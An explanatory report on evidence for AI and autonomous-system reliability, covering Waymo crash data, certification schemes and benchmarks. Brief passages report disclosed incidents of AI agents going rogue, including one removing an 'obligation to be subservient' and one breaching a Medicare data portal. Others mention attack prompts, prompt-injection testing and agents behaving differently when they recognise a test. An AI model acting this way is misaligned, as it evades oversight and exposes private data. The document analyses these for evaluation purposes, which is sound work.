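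Waymo has an interest in these results, so an outside check matters. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, did one in July 2026. It read the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and selected the crashes serious enough that a human driver would have had to report them to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in almost 50 million driverless miles, while human drivers had 900,509 in about 222 billion miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. Waymo's rate per mile was 68% lower. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports an 81% reduction for injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

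IIHS also found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. Drivers have much less control over being hit from behind, which helps to explain the weakest result in the table.

### Objections to the comparison

**Empty cars.** *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) shows that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. Nobody inside an empty car can be hurt, so empty miles lower the number of injury crashes even if the driving is no better. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle fell by 83%, and that airbags in its cars inflate whether or not anyone is on board. This is a good reply, and the drop in pedestrian injuries also supports it.

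**Unreported human crashes.** Operators of driverless cars have to report even minor contact, but human drivers often don't call the police after a crash. Waymo therefore raises the human injury crash rate, assuming that 32% of these crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 73% instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate and may differ between cities, but no plausible value would eliminate the reduction.

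The human benchmark for Waymo includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. Comparing Waymo with this benchmark shows whether its service is safer than the traffic it joins, which is useful for a city to know. A passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober professional driver needs a different comparison, and Waymo says that nobody publishes the data for one. Insurance claims partly fill the gap. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers of recent car models.

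**Matching the conditions.** Waymo's adjustment accounts for where its cars drive but not for the time of day. This may matter most in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes while IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable ones. The studies count different crashes over different periods, so they don't contradict each other, but they give very different impressions of the same cars. In Austin, IIHS found a rate 4% higher than the human one, but this means very little because the cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there, enough for about two crashes at the average human rate.

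All of these comparisons depend on mileage that the operator chooses to publish. Only Waymo published enough for IIHS to use. Eric Teoh, who led the IIHS study, warned that the current data collection system could not track a large expansion, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026).

### Injuries, but not yet deaths

The record now supports the claim that Waymo's fleet has been involved in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on surface streets in these four cities. It also supports a claim about serious injuries, although that claim is based on only three crashes. It does not support claims about driving in snow, which is rare in these cities, about driving on freeways, which the comparisons leave out, or about other companies' cars.

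Waymo's record doesn't yet support a claim about deaths. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison, and it reports deaths only together with serious injuries. Its 271 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that number applies only if nobody has died in any crash involving the cars, including crashes that other drivers caused. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles, and with two, about 578 million. The benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is also a 2013 national average that includes freeways and motorcycles, so it isn't the right one for city taxis.

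Waymo's cars may well cause far fewer deaths than human drivers. But even a fleet with a death rate 80% below the human one would have only about a 55% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, so a death within that distance would not show that the cars were dangerous.

### Cruise loses its permits

A single event can sometimes settle a question about a system's reliability that millions of miles of driving can't. In 2023 Cruise, owned by General Motors, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco with the state's permission. On 2 October one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, the victim of a hit-and-run, about 20 feet, according to Silicon Republic's *California suspends Cruise’s robotaxi permit over safety risks* (2023). On 24 October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles immediately suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service, with no end date.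 Cruise could still test its cars with a safety driver.

California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives four legal grounds for the suspension: Cruise's vehicles were not safe for public operation, its practices required immediate suspension, its conduct made its testing an unreasonable risk, and it had misrepresented safety information. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reports that the company had failed to disclose full details of a collision.

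The department didn't need to show that Cruise's cars crashed more often than human drivers, so the suspension isn't evidence that they did. A crash-rate study would have counted the collision as one injury crash among many, but to a regulator it was evidence that a car could keep moving with a person underneath it, a fault presumably present in other cars running the same software. The misrepresentation mattered separately, because a regulator who can't trust an operator's account of one crash has less reason to trust the rest of its record.

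### Agents and the missing denominator

Language-model agents have no equivalent of Waymo's mileage record. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), based on a survey of 306 practitioners and 20 case studies, found that 68% of the agents ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and that 74% of teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Practitioners named reliability as their biggest problem, but the survey doesn't give a failure rate. Its findings suggest that such a rate would be hard to interpret, because staff may correct an agent's mistakes before customers see them. The complaints record then reflects the work of both the agent and the staff, so a company can't use it to judge how reliable the agent would be without them.

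Published incidents are the other main source. In September 2026 OpenAI released six reports of its agents misbehaving, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). One agent had removed an "obligation to be subservient". OpenAI was also introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By 16 October the company had published 19 cases, most from May or June. The latest four involved financial, medical and government data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI rated two of them critical, yet it didn't discover or disclose them until months later. In one case, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government didn't hear about it until September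 (Information Age, 2026, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

These reports establish that such failures happen, and they give testers specific behaviour to look for. We can't calculate from them how often an agent fails, because they don't include the total number of tasks. Nineteen incidents would be a rate of one in a thousand if there were 19,000 tasks, but one in a hundred million if there were 1.9 billion. Even with the total, we could calculate only the rate of incidents that OpenAI found and chose to publish, and the long delays suggest that finding them is difficult. A company that improves its monitoring will report more incidents from the same agents.

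The number of failures can rise while a system improves. Suppose a shop's refund agent overpays 12 customers in January and 18 in February. If it handled 10,000 requests in January and 30,000 in February, its rate of overpayment fell by half, from 0.12% to 0.06%. Lin and colleagues make the same point about any AI system that gains users. The right unit also depends on the claim. A rate of data breaches should count only the tasks in which the agent could reach private data, because including millions of harmless chats would make the rate look tiny.

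Researchers who don't know how much a system has been used can still compare its kinds of failure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for every driverless operator that has to report its crashes. But the mix of failures is easy to misread. Waymo's rate of injury crashes in which one vehicle runs into the back of another is 44% lower than the rate expected from human drivers. Yet such crashes make up 47% of Waymo's injury crashes and only 15% of those expected from human drivers, so someone who saw only the shares might conclude that Waymo's cars are unusually prone to them.

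### When the system changes

Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software and hardware. The company argues that researchers also pool data for other safety technology and that smaller groups would give less certain results. It adds that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown so much. The pooled record is a reasonable basis for judging how the service has affected road safety so far, but a weaker one for trusting a new version. Waymo instead assesses each new version before release through a separate process that includes a safety case, its name for an assurance case.

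Dividing the record by version matters more when the failure is rarer. If ten versions had each driven a tenth of the 271 million miles, each would have about 19 injury crashes, compared with about 106 for human drivers over the same distance, which is still a clear difference. For deaths, 27 million miles without one would support only the claim that a version's rate is below about 11 per 100 million miles, ten times the human average that Kalra and Paddock used.

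Pooling records from different versions can also hide a bad update. Suppose earlier versions of a refund agent failed on 48 of 48,000 requests, and the newest has failed on 40 of its first 2,000. The pooled failure rate is 0.18%, but the version now in use has failed on 2% of its requests.

An old record can still count for a new version if evidence connects the two. The easiest case is a change that can't affect the behaviour in question. If a separate program blocks every overpayment, and that program hasn't changed, its record on overpayments still applies when the language model is replaced. It is much harder to argue that a change to the model itself leaves any behaviour unaffected, because retraining can alter all of the model's behaviour.

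For such changes, the shop can run both versions on the same past requests and have people examine every case in which they differ. This is cheap, but a past conversation shows only how the customer answered the old agent. If the new agent asks a different question, a live or simulated customer has to answer it. The shop can therefore also send a small, random share of live requests to the new version and the rest to the old one. Both versions then serve a similar mix of customers in the same week, which allows a fair comparison that field records usually don't.

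An operator's history of updates also matters. If two of a shop's last thirty updates made the agent worse, the shop has some basis for its confidence in the next one. It can use this confidence to shorten its test through conservative Bayesian inference, described earlier. Suppose about 3,000 clean requests have shown that the old version fails no more than 0.1% of the time. If the shop is 80% sure that the new version is as good, it needs 173 clean trials instead of 299 to support a claim of 99% reliability.

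A safety researcher who has applied this approach to Kalra and Paddock's problem points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, that past evidence is certain to be relevant only if nothing has changed, including how people use the system. If Waymo expanded into a city with snow, for example, its record would become weaker evidence even if its software stayed the same.

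## Certification schemes: what the certifier examines and what the certificate says

Certifiers use tests, proofs and records of use, but many rely at least as much on documents describing how the developer worked. How much a certificate reveals about reliability therefore depends on what the certifier examined.

### From application to certificate

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three roles. The applicant, such as the maker of a refund agent seeking a product certificate, controls the thing under assessment. The assessor evaluates it, and the certifier issues the certificate. One body can be both assessor and certifier.

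The applicant and the certifier first agree on the scope, such as version 4.2 of the agent handling refunds under £500 in English with a named payment tool. The certifier's scheme sets the requirement, such as 99% reliability with 95% confidence and no payment above the original price. The assessor then gathers evidence, which might include 299 trials without a failure, a proof about the program that blocks overpayments, and records of how the maker tests its updates.

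Under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, someone who took no part in the assessment has to review the evidence and make the decision. This is a safeguard because an assessor who has spent weeks with the applicant's staff may find it awkward to refuse them. If the decision is to certify, the certifier issues a document that identifies the holder, the product, the requirement and the scope.

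Surveillance starts once the certificate is in force. AI CERTs, a training company, describes a certificate from the US safety company UL that lasts three years and requires a surveillance visit every year. UL can suspend the certificate without notice if the product changes, and a manufacturer that loses the certificate must remove UL's mark. Annual visits suit a product that rarely changes, but an AI agent that handles refunds might go through fifty versions between visits, so its certifier would need to be told about each update and decide which ones require a new test.

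Cihon and colleagues describe two ways certification can fail. The certificate may be wrong about the product, for example because the applicant misled the assessor. Or the product may meet a requirement that doesn't achieve the scheme's purpose, as when a refund agent passes every politeness test but still pays the wrong people. To prevent the first failure, they recommend continuous assessment by independent assessors who collect their own evidence instead of relying only on the applicant's documents.

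### Products, processes, management systems and people

Certificates also differ in what they cover:

| What the certifier approves | What the certifier examines | What it would mean for a refund agent | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A product | The agent's behaviour and design | This version meets the requirement within the scope | The next version may be worse |
| A development process | Plans, specifications, reviews and test records | The maker built the agent by the required method | The specification may be wrong |
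| A management system | Policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits | The company has an organised way of managing its AI | Any one of its agents may perform badly |
| A person | Exam results and experience | An engineer knows how to test agents | The employer may ignore the engineer's advice |

The indirect kinds are useful because outsiders cannot observe some facts about a product. A customer could use a refund agent for years without learning whether its maker tested it properly before release. Only someone with inside information can check such facts, which Cihon and colleagues call "Potemkin attributes".

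Some evidence suggests that certifying management works. Cihon and colleagues report that studies of ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, found that certified companies were more likely to have the required practices, and that companies with those practices had better environmental results. These are correlations, so part of the explanation may be that well-run companies are more likely to apply. Environmental management also changes more slowly than AI models do.

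### Aircraft software and the billion-hour target

For large passenger aircraft, regulators want any failure that would probably cause a crash to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Their guidance derives this limit from past accident rates. Serious accidents used to occur about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them, which gives one per billion hours for each. They acknowledge in the guidance that the figure of 100 is arbitrary.

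Engineers can use records of how hydraulic pumps wear out to estimate how often a pump and its backup will both fail. Software doesn't wear out, and Butler and Finelli showed that testing can't establish such a low failure rate. Aviation therefore relies largely on DO-178C, a 2011 industry standard that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the US and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept. It grades software from A to E according to how much harm a failure could do. A developer has to meet 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. The objectives cover planning, requirements, design, reviews and testing, and the developer has to trace every piece of code to a requirement.

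For test coverage, level A also requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. If a program pays a refund when the goods have come back and the customer's card is valid, this takes three cases: both conditions true, only the first false, and only the second false. DO-178C doesn't assign a failure rate even to software that meets level A. Nobody can measure that rate, so regulators instead accept compliance with level A as evidence of a careful process.

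Machine learning fits this method badly. The code of a neural network consists mostly of multiplication and addition, and a few inputs may run every line. The network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can trace any one of them to a requirement.

A 2024 EASA concept paper sets out an approach called "learning assurance". The developer defines the conditions in which the system will operate, shows that the training and test data cover them, and verifies both the trained model and the version that runs on the aircraft's hardware. The paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI, which builds on this approach.

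The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. A regulator can approve a fixed model as a version of a design, but a model that keeps learning would need continuing assurance because it may no longer behave like the one the regulator examined. The FAA proposes to start with low-risk uses and extend its methods as it gains experience.

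The FAA usually gets involved early in the development of a safety system, while the US road-safety regulator tends to get involved near the end, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). Early involvement matters more when the evidence is about the development process, because it is hard to work out afterwards how a developer chose its training data.

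### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had a new software function, MCAS, that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. It relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The software did what its requirements specified, but there was a mistake in the safety assessment behind them. Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it quickly. The rules forbid a design in which a single failure can be catastrophic, but allow one in which a single failure has major effects. Under Boeing's rating, they therefore allowed the software to depend on one sensor.

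The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of pilots' responses left out the cause of the activation, a false sensor reading. Such a reading also sets off other warnings, including a shaking control column and alerts about speed and altitude. The pilots in the simulator faced only the nose-down movement, so Boeing had never tested its assumption about their responses under the conditions of a real sensor failure. According to a 2020 report by a committee of the US House of Representatives, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten and described the outcome as catastrophic.

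Regulators grounded the aircraft in March 2019. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and limited how often it could activate.

Certifiers of AI systems are likely to encounter the same kind of assumption, since many developers rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes. A shop might argue that its AI system's wrong refunds do little harm because staff review every large payment. To test this, an assessor would have to give the staff a realistic workload, with errors hidden among hundreds of correct decisions, and count how many of the errors they catch.

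### Medical devices that change after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews individual medical devices. For an AI device, such as software that marks suspected strokes on brain scans, it reviews the intended use, how the software works, the data used to develop it, and test results, including results for different groups of patients and types of scanner. It also reviews the instructions, because a doctor who misunderstands the output of an accurate device can still harm a patient.

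Most AI devices take a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The new device must have the same intended use and be at least as safe and effective. Because the requirement is a comparison with another product, clearance doesn't imply that the device reaches any particular accuracy.

A significant change to a device normally requires a new submission. That discourages manufacturers from retraining their models, even when retraining would help patients. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes in advance. The FDA's final guidance on these plans for AI, published in December 2024, divides them into three parts:

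- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, including the results that the update must achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

Suppose the maker of the stroke software wants to retrain it for a new brand of scanner. The plan might require the updated model to detect at least 90% of strokes on scans from the new machine and to do no worse than before on scans from the old ones. The maker can release the update under the plan, without another submission, only if it meets both requirements. Training the software to detect a different disease would change its intended use, so the plan couldn't cover it.

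This is a good way to handle updates because the FDA sets the requirement before anyone knows the result. But a manufacturer could keep testing versions of a weak model until one passes by luck, or gradually fit the model to the test scans. A sound protocol therefore has to limit the number of attempts or require fresh test data. The same arrangement would suit a refund agent. Its certifier could approve a retesting procedure once instead of examining every weekly update.

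### ISO/IEC 42001: certifying the company's management

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for how an organisation manages AI. To be certified, an organisation needs an AI policy, clear responsibilities, a process for assessing risks and effects on people, internal audits, and regular reviews by senior managers. An outside auditor checks whether these arrangements exist and whether staff follow them. ISO (2025) added a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, to make the competence of auditing bodies more consistent.

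The standard sets no minimum success rate for any system. A company could hold the certificate while its refund agent fails on one request in ten, provided the company had assessed the risk, decided what to do about it and kept records. To prevent confusion, the rules for management-system certifiers forbid a company to put the certifier's mark on a product or use it in any way that suggests the product itself has been certified.

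The certificate is still useful to a buyer who wants to know whether a supplier will notice and correct a bad update, but it doesn't help much in choosing between two agents.

### CertAInty: from an objective to a test

Researchers at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences developed the CertAInty scheme with the certification company CertX. It connects broad principles such as transparency to things an assessor can check. Forster, Schilling and colleagues, in *AI Assessment in Practice*, describe how they drew the scheme from 38 standards, laws and guidance documents. Each principle has objectives, and each objective has one or more "means of compliance", which are the actions or evidence that satisfy it:

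| Area | Objectives | Means of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 36 | 105 |
| Human oversight | 62 | 65 |
| Transparency | 29 | 53 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 | 17 |
| General | 5 | 14 |
| Safety | 2 | 6 |

Some means of compliance describe a process, some a document, and some a technical method. The team identified 95 technical methods for assessing models and built an automated pipeline to run such methods.

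One example of an objective is that the applicant should define measures of performance and reliability. To comply, the applicant chooses suitable measures for each task, states the performance it expects on the training, validation and test data, and justifies its choice. For an AI agent that issues refunds, the applicant might choose the share of refunds that are correct and state that it expects 97% on the test data.

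This makes the applicant's claim specific enough to check, which is an improvement on a promise to be "reliable". But as worded, the objective lets the applicant set the expected level. A maker that expects 90% and one that expects 99% could both satisfy it, so a buyer needs to see the number as well as the certificate. The applicant also supplies the initial risk assessment, which affects how rigorous the evaluation will be. The certifier checks that assessment against the categories in the EU's AI Act, so the applicant can't simply declare its own system low-risk.

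Forster and colleagues tried their methods on real systems, but they don't show that systems which pass go on to fail less often. When they described the scheme, it also did not yet cover data governance, fairness or privacy.

### AIUC-1: what is tested and what is documented

AIUC-1 is a certification for AI agents that a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched in 2025. It has 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls, according to a service listing, Cabahu's *axigetik*. The evidence comes in two parts:

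| | Technical tests | Operational controls |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | False statements, harmful output, and prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material an agent reads) | Policies, access rights, a list of risks, the company's own testing before release |
| Who checks | AIUC | An auditor that AIUC has accredited |
| How often | At least every three months | Once a year |

BSI, the British standards body, is one of the auditors. Its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's role as auditing governance, policies, processes and operational controls. Sensiba, another auditor, sends its report to AIUC, which issues the certificate. The certificate lasts 12 months, and the holder needs the quarterly tests to keep it valid, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which sells customer-service agents.

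A control that mentions testing may not require the auditor to test anything. For example, CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a control under which the company tests its own system before release. An auditor can confirm from records that the company ran those tests without rerunning them. Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, advises buyers to look closely at the sections on safety and society, where documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements.

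The number of tests varies widely between certified products. KPMG (2026) reports more than 900 for aIQ Capture, a platform it built, while ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, reports 5,835 across 14 categories of risk. These totals can't be converted into a success rate for ordinary work, because many of the tests are deliberate attacks, which ordinary customers rarely attempt. If the tests were a random sample of real use and the product had passed them all, 900 would support a reliability of about 99.7%, and 5,835 about 99.95%. A buyer would learn more from the number of failures in each category than from these totals.

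Zeltser raises three concerns about the scheme's structure. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit and with which tools and data. The vendor also chooses and pays its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that certified agents qualify for. Zeltser compares this with the credit-rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, took fees from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified bad agents. This gives AIUC an incentive to certify carefully, but its strength depends on how many certified agents AIUC insures and how much of each loss it bears.

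AIUC also helps applicants pass. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a process of about four to eight weeks in which AIUC's team finds gaps in an applicant's arrangements, works with the applicant to fix them, and then runs the technical tests. ISO/IEC 17065 forbids product certifiers from consulting for their clients, because a certifier that helped design a safeguard would be judging its own work.

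In October 2026 AIUC announced a partnership with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Their joint offering combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). SOC 2 is an accounting firm's report on a service company's controls, such as those that protect customers' data. The partners are still piloting the joint offering and expect to launch it fully in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

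The partnership could answer part of Zeltser's criticism, since accountants work under professional rules that AIUC doesn't write. Documentary evidence still can't replace testing, though. A SOC 2 report might establish that only authorised staff can change a refund agent's instructions, but the buyer would need tests to learn how often the agent pays the wrong amount.

### AILuminate: a grade with rules attached

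AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry association MLCommons, falls between characterisation and certification. It measures how often a chatbot gives an unacceptable answer to prompts in 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and privacy, and converts the results into an overall grade and a grade for each hazard. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) says the overall grade should help non-experts with yes-or-no questions such as whether to buy a system.

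To calculate most of the grades, MLCommons divides a system's rate of violations by that of a reference, which it draws from the best-scoring small models with relatively open weights. It takes the two best and uses the worse of their scores:

| Grade | Requirement in version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% of responses violate the standard |
| Very Good | No more than half the reference rate |
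| Good | More than 0.5 but less than 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | At least 1.5 but less than 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

A relative grade can change even if the system stays the same. Suppose 2.4% of a chatbot's answers are violations. It earns a Good if the reference rate is 2%, a Fair if better small models lower the reference rate to 1.2%, and a Poor if they lower it to 0.8%. Ghosh and colleagues intend the standard to rise in this way. A buyer with a fixed limit needs to know the underlying rate, as with the Princeton robustness ratios.

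A group of AI models marks the answers. Ghosh and colleagues tuned it to miss few violations, so it wrongly flags many acceptable answers. This error partly cancels out in the relative grades because the group also wrongly flags the reference's answers. It does not cancel out for the Excellent grade, which has a fixed limit. If the group wrongly flagged even 1% of acceptable answers, a perfect chatbot's measured violation rate would be ten times that limit. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty in a result can span several grades.

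AILuminate's rules for developers resemble a certifier's conditions:

- A developer has to state the benchmark's version. It must label results from a withdrawn version as obsolete and unsuitable for safety decisions.
- The advertised system must have the same model weights, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and safety features as the tested one. A system with a new prompt counts as untested.
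- The rules discourage methods that raise the score without a matching gain in safety, such as training a model to refuse whole topics because they appear in the benchmark.

MLCommons can restrict the use of its trademarks, publish corrections or permanently ban a system, even for an accidental violation. Its rules on changes to a system are stricter than those of many certificates. But nobody attests that a graded chatbot is fit for a particular use, and Ghosh and colleagues warn that no evaluation can guarantee safety. Version 1.0 of the benchmark tests only one prompt and one answer at a time, and it does not test against expert attackers. Ghosh and colleagues describe a preliminary study in which the company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its attack prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of adjustment.

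### Whether anyone checks that the evidence is true

Fresz, Göbels and colleagues interviewed 15 experts on AI and certification between January and March 2024 for *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024). They recruited the experts from their own professional networks, and all were from or living in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. The interviews followed a loose set of questions, mainly about explainable AI (XAI), meaning tools that try to show why a model made a decision. Two researchers sorted the answers into themes.

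Two interviewees made a broader criticism, that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence fits the requirements of a standard but have no process for checking whether the evidence is correct. Fresz and colleagues paraphrase this view, and their small sample from one region can't show how common the problem is. The criticism isn't true of all certification, since AIUC runs its own tests and many product certifiers test samples in a laboratory. It applies better to schemes that depend on the applicant's documents. It also fits the 737 MAX, for which Boeing's safety assessment had the required form but relied on a false assumption about pilots.

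Another expert explained why certifiers could once reasonably trust such evidence. Certifiers assumed that a program that handled one typical case correctly would handle similar cases correctly, and that a competent programmer wouldn't produce errors that look random. Neither assumption is safe for a model that learned its behaviour from data. A refund agent may handle a request correctly but fail when the same request is worded differently, as the Princeton experiment showed.

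Explanation tools can produce false evidence even when no one intends to deceive. Two tools may give different reasons for the same decision, and nothing in the output shows which is right. Most interviewees expected such tools to help developers find errors but to contribute little to certification. If a manufacturer submits an explanation as evidence, either the manufacturer has to guarantee that it is correct, which Fresz and colleagues consider hardly possible with current tools, or the certifier needs enough expertise to examine how the tool produced it.

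## What a characterisation can and cannot justify

Accurate reliability measurements are not enough to decide whether to use a system. Rabanser and colleagues treat good reliability scores as necessary for deploying an agent, but warn that people who take the scores as sufficient may use them to justify deploying it too early. A company with a reliability profile therefore needs to know which decisions the profile supports and which need more evidence.

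### Five decisions that a profile supports

| Decision | What a profile can justify | What needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing systems | Agent A did better than agent B under the tested conditions | Agent A will do better in our shop |
| Finding weak conditions | The agent does badly when a tool fails | The agent has no other weakness |
| Restricting use | Staff should take over when a tool fails | The agent is good enough for everything else |
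| Designing a certification test | The test should include tool failures and be of a certain size | The agent would pass it |
| Rejecting a system | The agent falls short of the requirement in one condition | An agent with no bad results is fit for use |

Comparisons between agents depend on the mix of requests. In the earlier example, a shop's refund agent succeeded on 98% of ordinary requests, 93% of reworded ones and 80% of those during a tool failure. Suppose a rival succeeds on 96%, 95% and 92%. With the shop's present mix, the first agent's average success rate is 0.7 percentage points higher. If tool failures rose from 5% to 15% of requests, and ordinary requests fell to match, the rival would lead by the same margin, although neither agent's profile had changed.

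A real weakness is reason enough to restrict an agent, even if the tester knows little else about it. The profile supports trusting the agent with the remaining requests only to the extent that the tests covered them.

A profile also helps a developer plan for certification. Suppose the certifier requires 95% success on average. If the first agent's true average is 96.35%, the test needs about 1,500 requests to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the agent meets the requirement. A developer who can't run a test that large may prefer to improve the agent first. The certifier should use new requests, because the developer may have adjusted the agent until it could handle the old ones.

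### Why a bad result counts for more than a good one

A single overpayment refutes the claim that an agent never overpays, but no number of correct payments proves it. If an agent must succeed on at least 99% of requests, one failure isn't enough to reject it, since an agent with a success rate of exactly 99% has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 requests. The chance that such an agent fails four or more times is less than 2%, so four failures would be a good reason to reject it.

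Rejecting a system also depends on premises. The failure has to be genuine, fall within the scope of the claim and come from the current version. A failure may not be genuine if the task itself is faulty, and nearly half of τ-bench's original airline tasks contained errors. But a tester can usually check all three premises by examining the cases that failed, whereas a claim that the system is fit also depends on cases that nobody tested.

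Safety engineers have turned this asymmetry into a rule. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which describes a method for justifying claims about critical systems, calls a reason for doubt a "defeater". A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as an overpayment in the shop's records. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, such as a grader that overlooks overpayments.

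*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to the most advanced AI models. Until the developer resolves a defeater, or doubt about a claim, that claim and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported. The developer can refute the doubt, change the system or the argument, or accept the doubt as residual. Accepting some doubts makes the rule workable, but a team under time pressure could use this option to dismiss a serious problem. Anyone relying on the claim should therefore ask for the list of accepted doubts.

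### Six premises behind a claim of fitness

Good results establish that a system is fit for a job only together with these premises:

1. A requirement. Someone has to say what counts as a failure and how many failures are tolerable, and competent graders have to agree on which cases are failures. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an evaluation in which three certified psychiatrists rated the safety of language models in mental health. Their agreement came to between 0.09 and 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A 95% pass rate would mean little if it depended on such ratings.
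2. A demand distribution. The tester has to know what mix of requests the system will meet, or sample from that mix directly.
3. Coverage of the operating envelope. If the claim includes requests in Spanish, the test has to include them too.
4. Enough data on rare failures. Suppose an agent makes a £10,000 mistake once in every 5,000 requests. A test of 300 requests has a 94% chance of missing it.
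5. An unchanged system. The prompt, model and tools in use have to be the ones that the tester examined, or someone has to show that the differences don't matter.
6. The same behaviour under test as in use. An agent may behave differently if it recognises a test, or if the test gives it help that customers won't, like the leaked answers in Princeton's early GAIA set-up. More tests of the same kind won't reveal the difference, so testers have to compare the results with records of use.

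### No violations in 26 tasks

Suppose an agent attempts the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors five times each and never breaks a rule. (This is hypothetical. In Princeton's tests GPT-5.5 broke a rule in about 6% of tasks.) As in the earlier calculation with these tasks, the zero-failure bound depends on how the tester counts the runs:

| How the tester counts | Violation rate is at most (95% confidence) | Question that the bound answers |
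|---|---|---|
| 130 independent trials | 2.3% | How often would the agent break a rule if it repeated these same 26 tasks? |
| 26 independent trials | 10.9% | How often would it break a rule on new tasks, if these 26 were a random sample of them? |

A company that wants to use the agent needs to answer the second question, because its customers will bring new tasks. An agent that always breaks a rule on 6% of tasks, and never on the rest, has a 20% chance of completing 26 random tasks without a violation. Repeating each task five times doesn't reduce that chance.

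The τ-bench tasks aren't a random sample of real requests, so neither bound covers untested tasks. The safety check also covered only four rules: make no unauthorised changes, charge and refund the right amounts, verify the customer's identity, and resist attempts to get round the airline's policy. An agent could break any other rule and still have no recorded violations.

### When evidence settles a decision

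Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, state the general problem as a mathematical condition. Let E(s) be the evidence that a test records about a system s, and D(s) the right decision about that system. The evidence settles the decision only if some rule φ gives

D(s) = φ(E(s))

for every system that might come up. This is the same as saying that no two systems with the same evidence call for different decisions.

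Suppose two refund agents have identical success rates of 98%, 93% and 80% in the three conditions. When the first agent fails, it passes the customer to a member of staff. When the second fails, it pays the wrong amount. The shop should probably accept the first and refuse the second, but their profiles are the same, so any average, grade or ranking computed from those three rates will be the same too. To tell the agents apart, the shop has to measure something else, such as how often each one pays the wrong amount.

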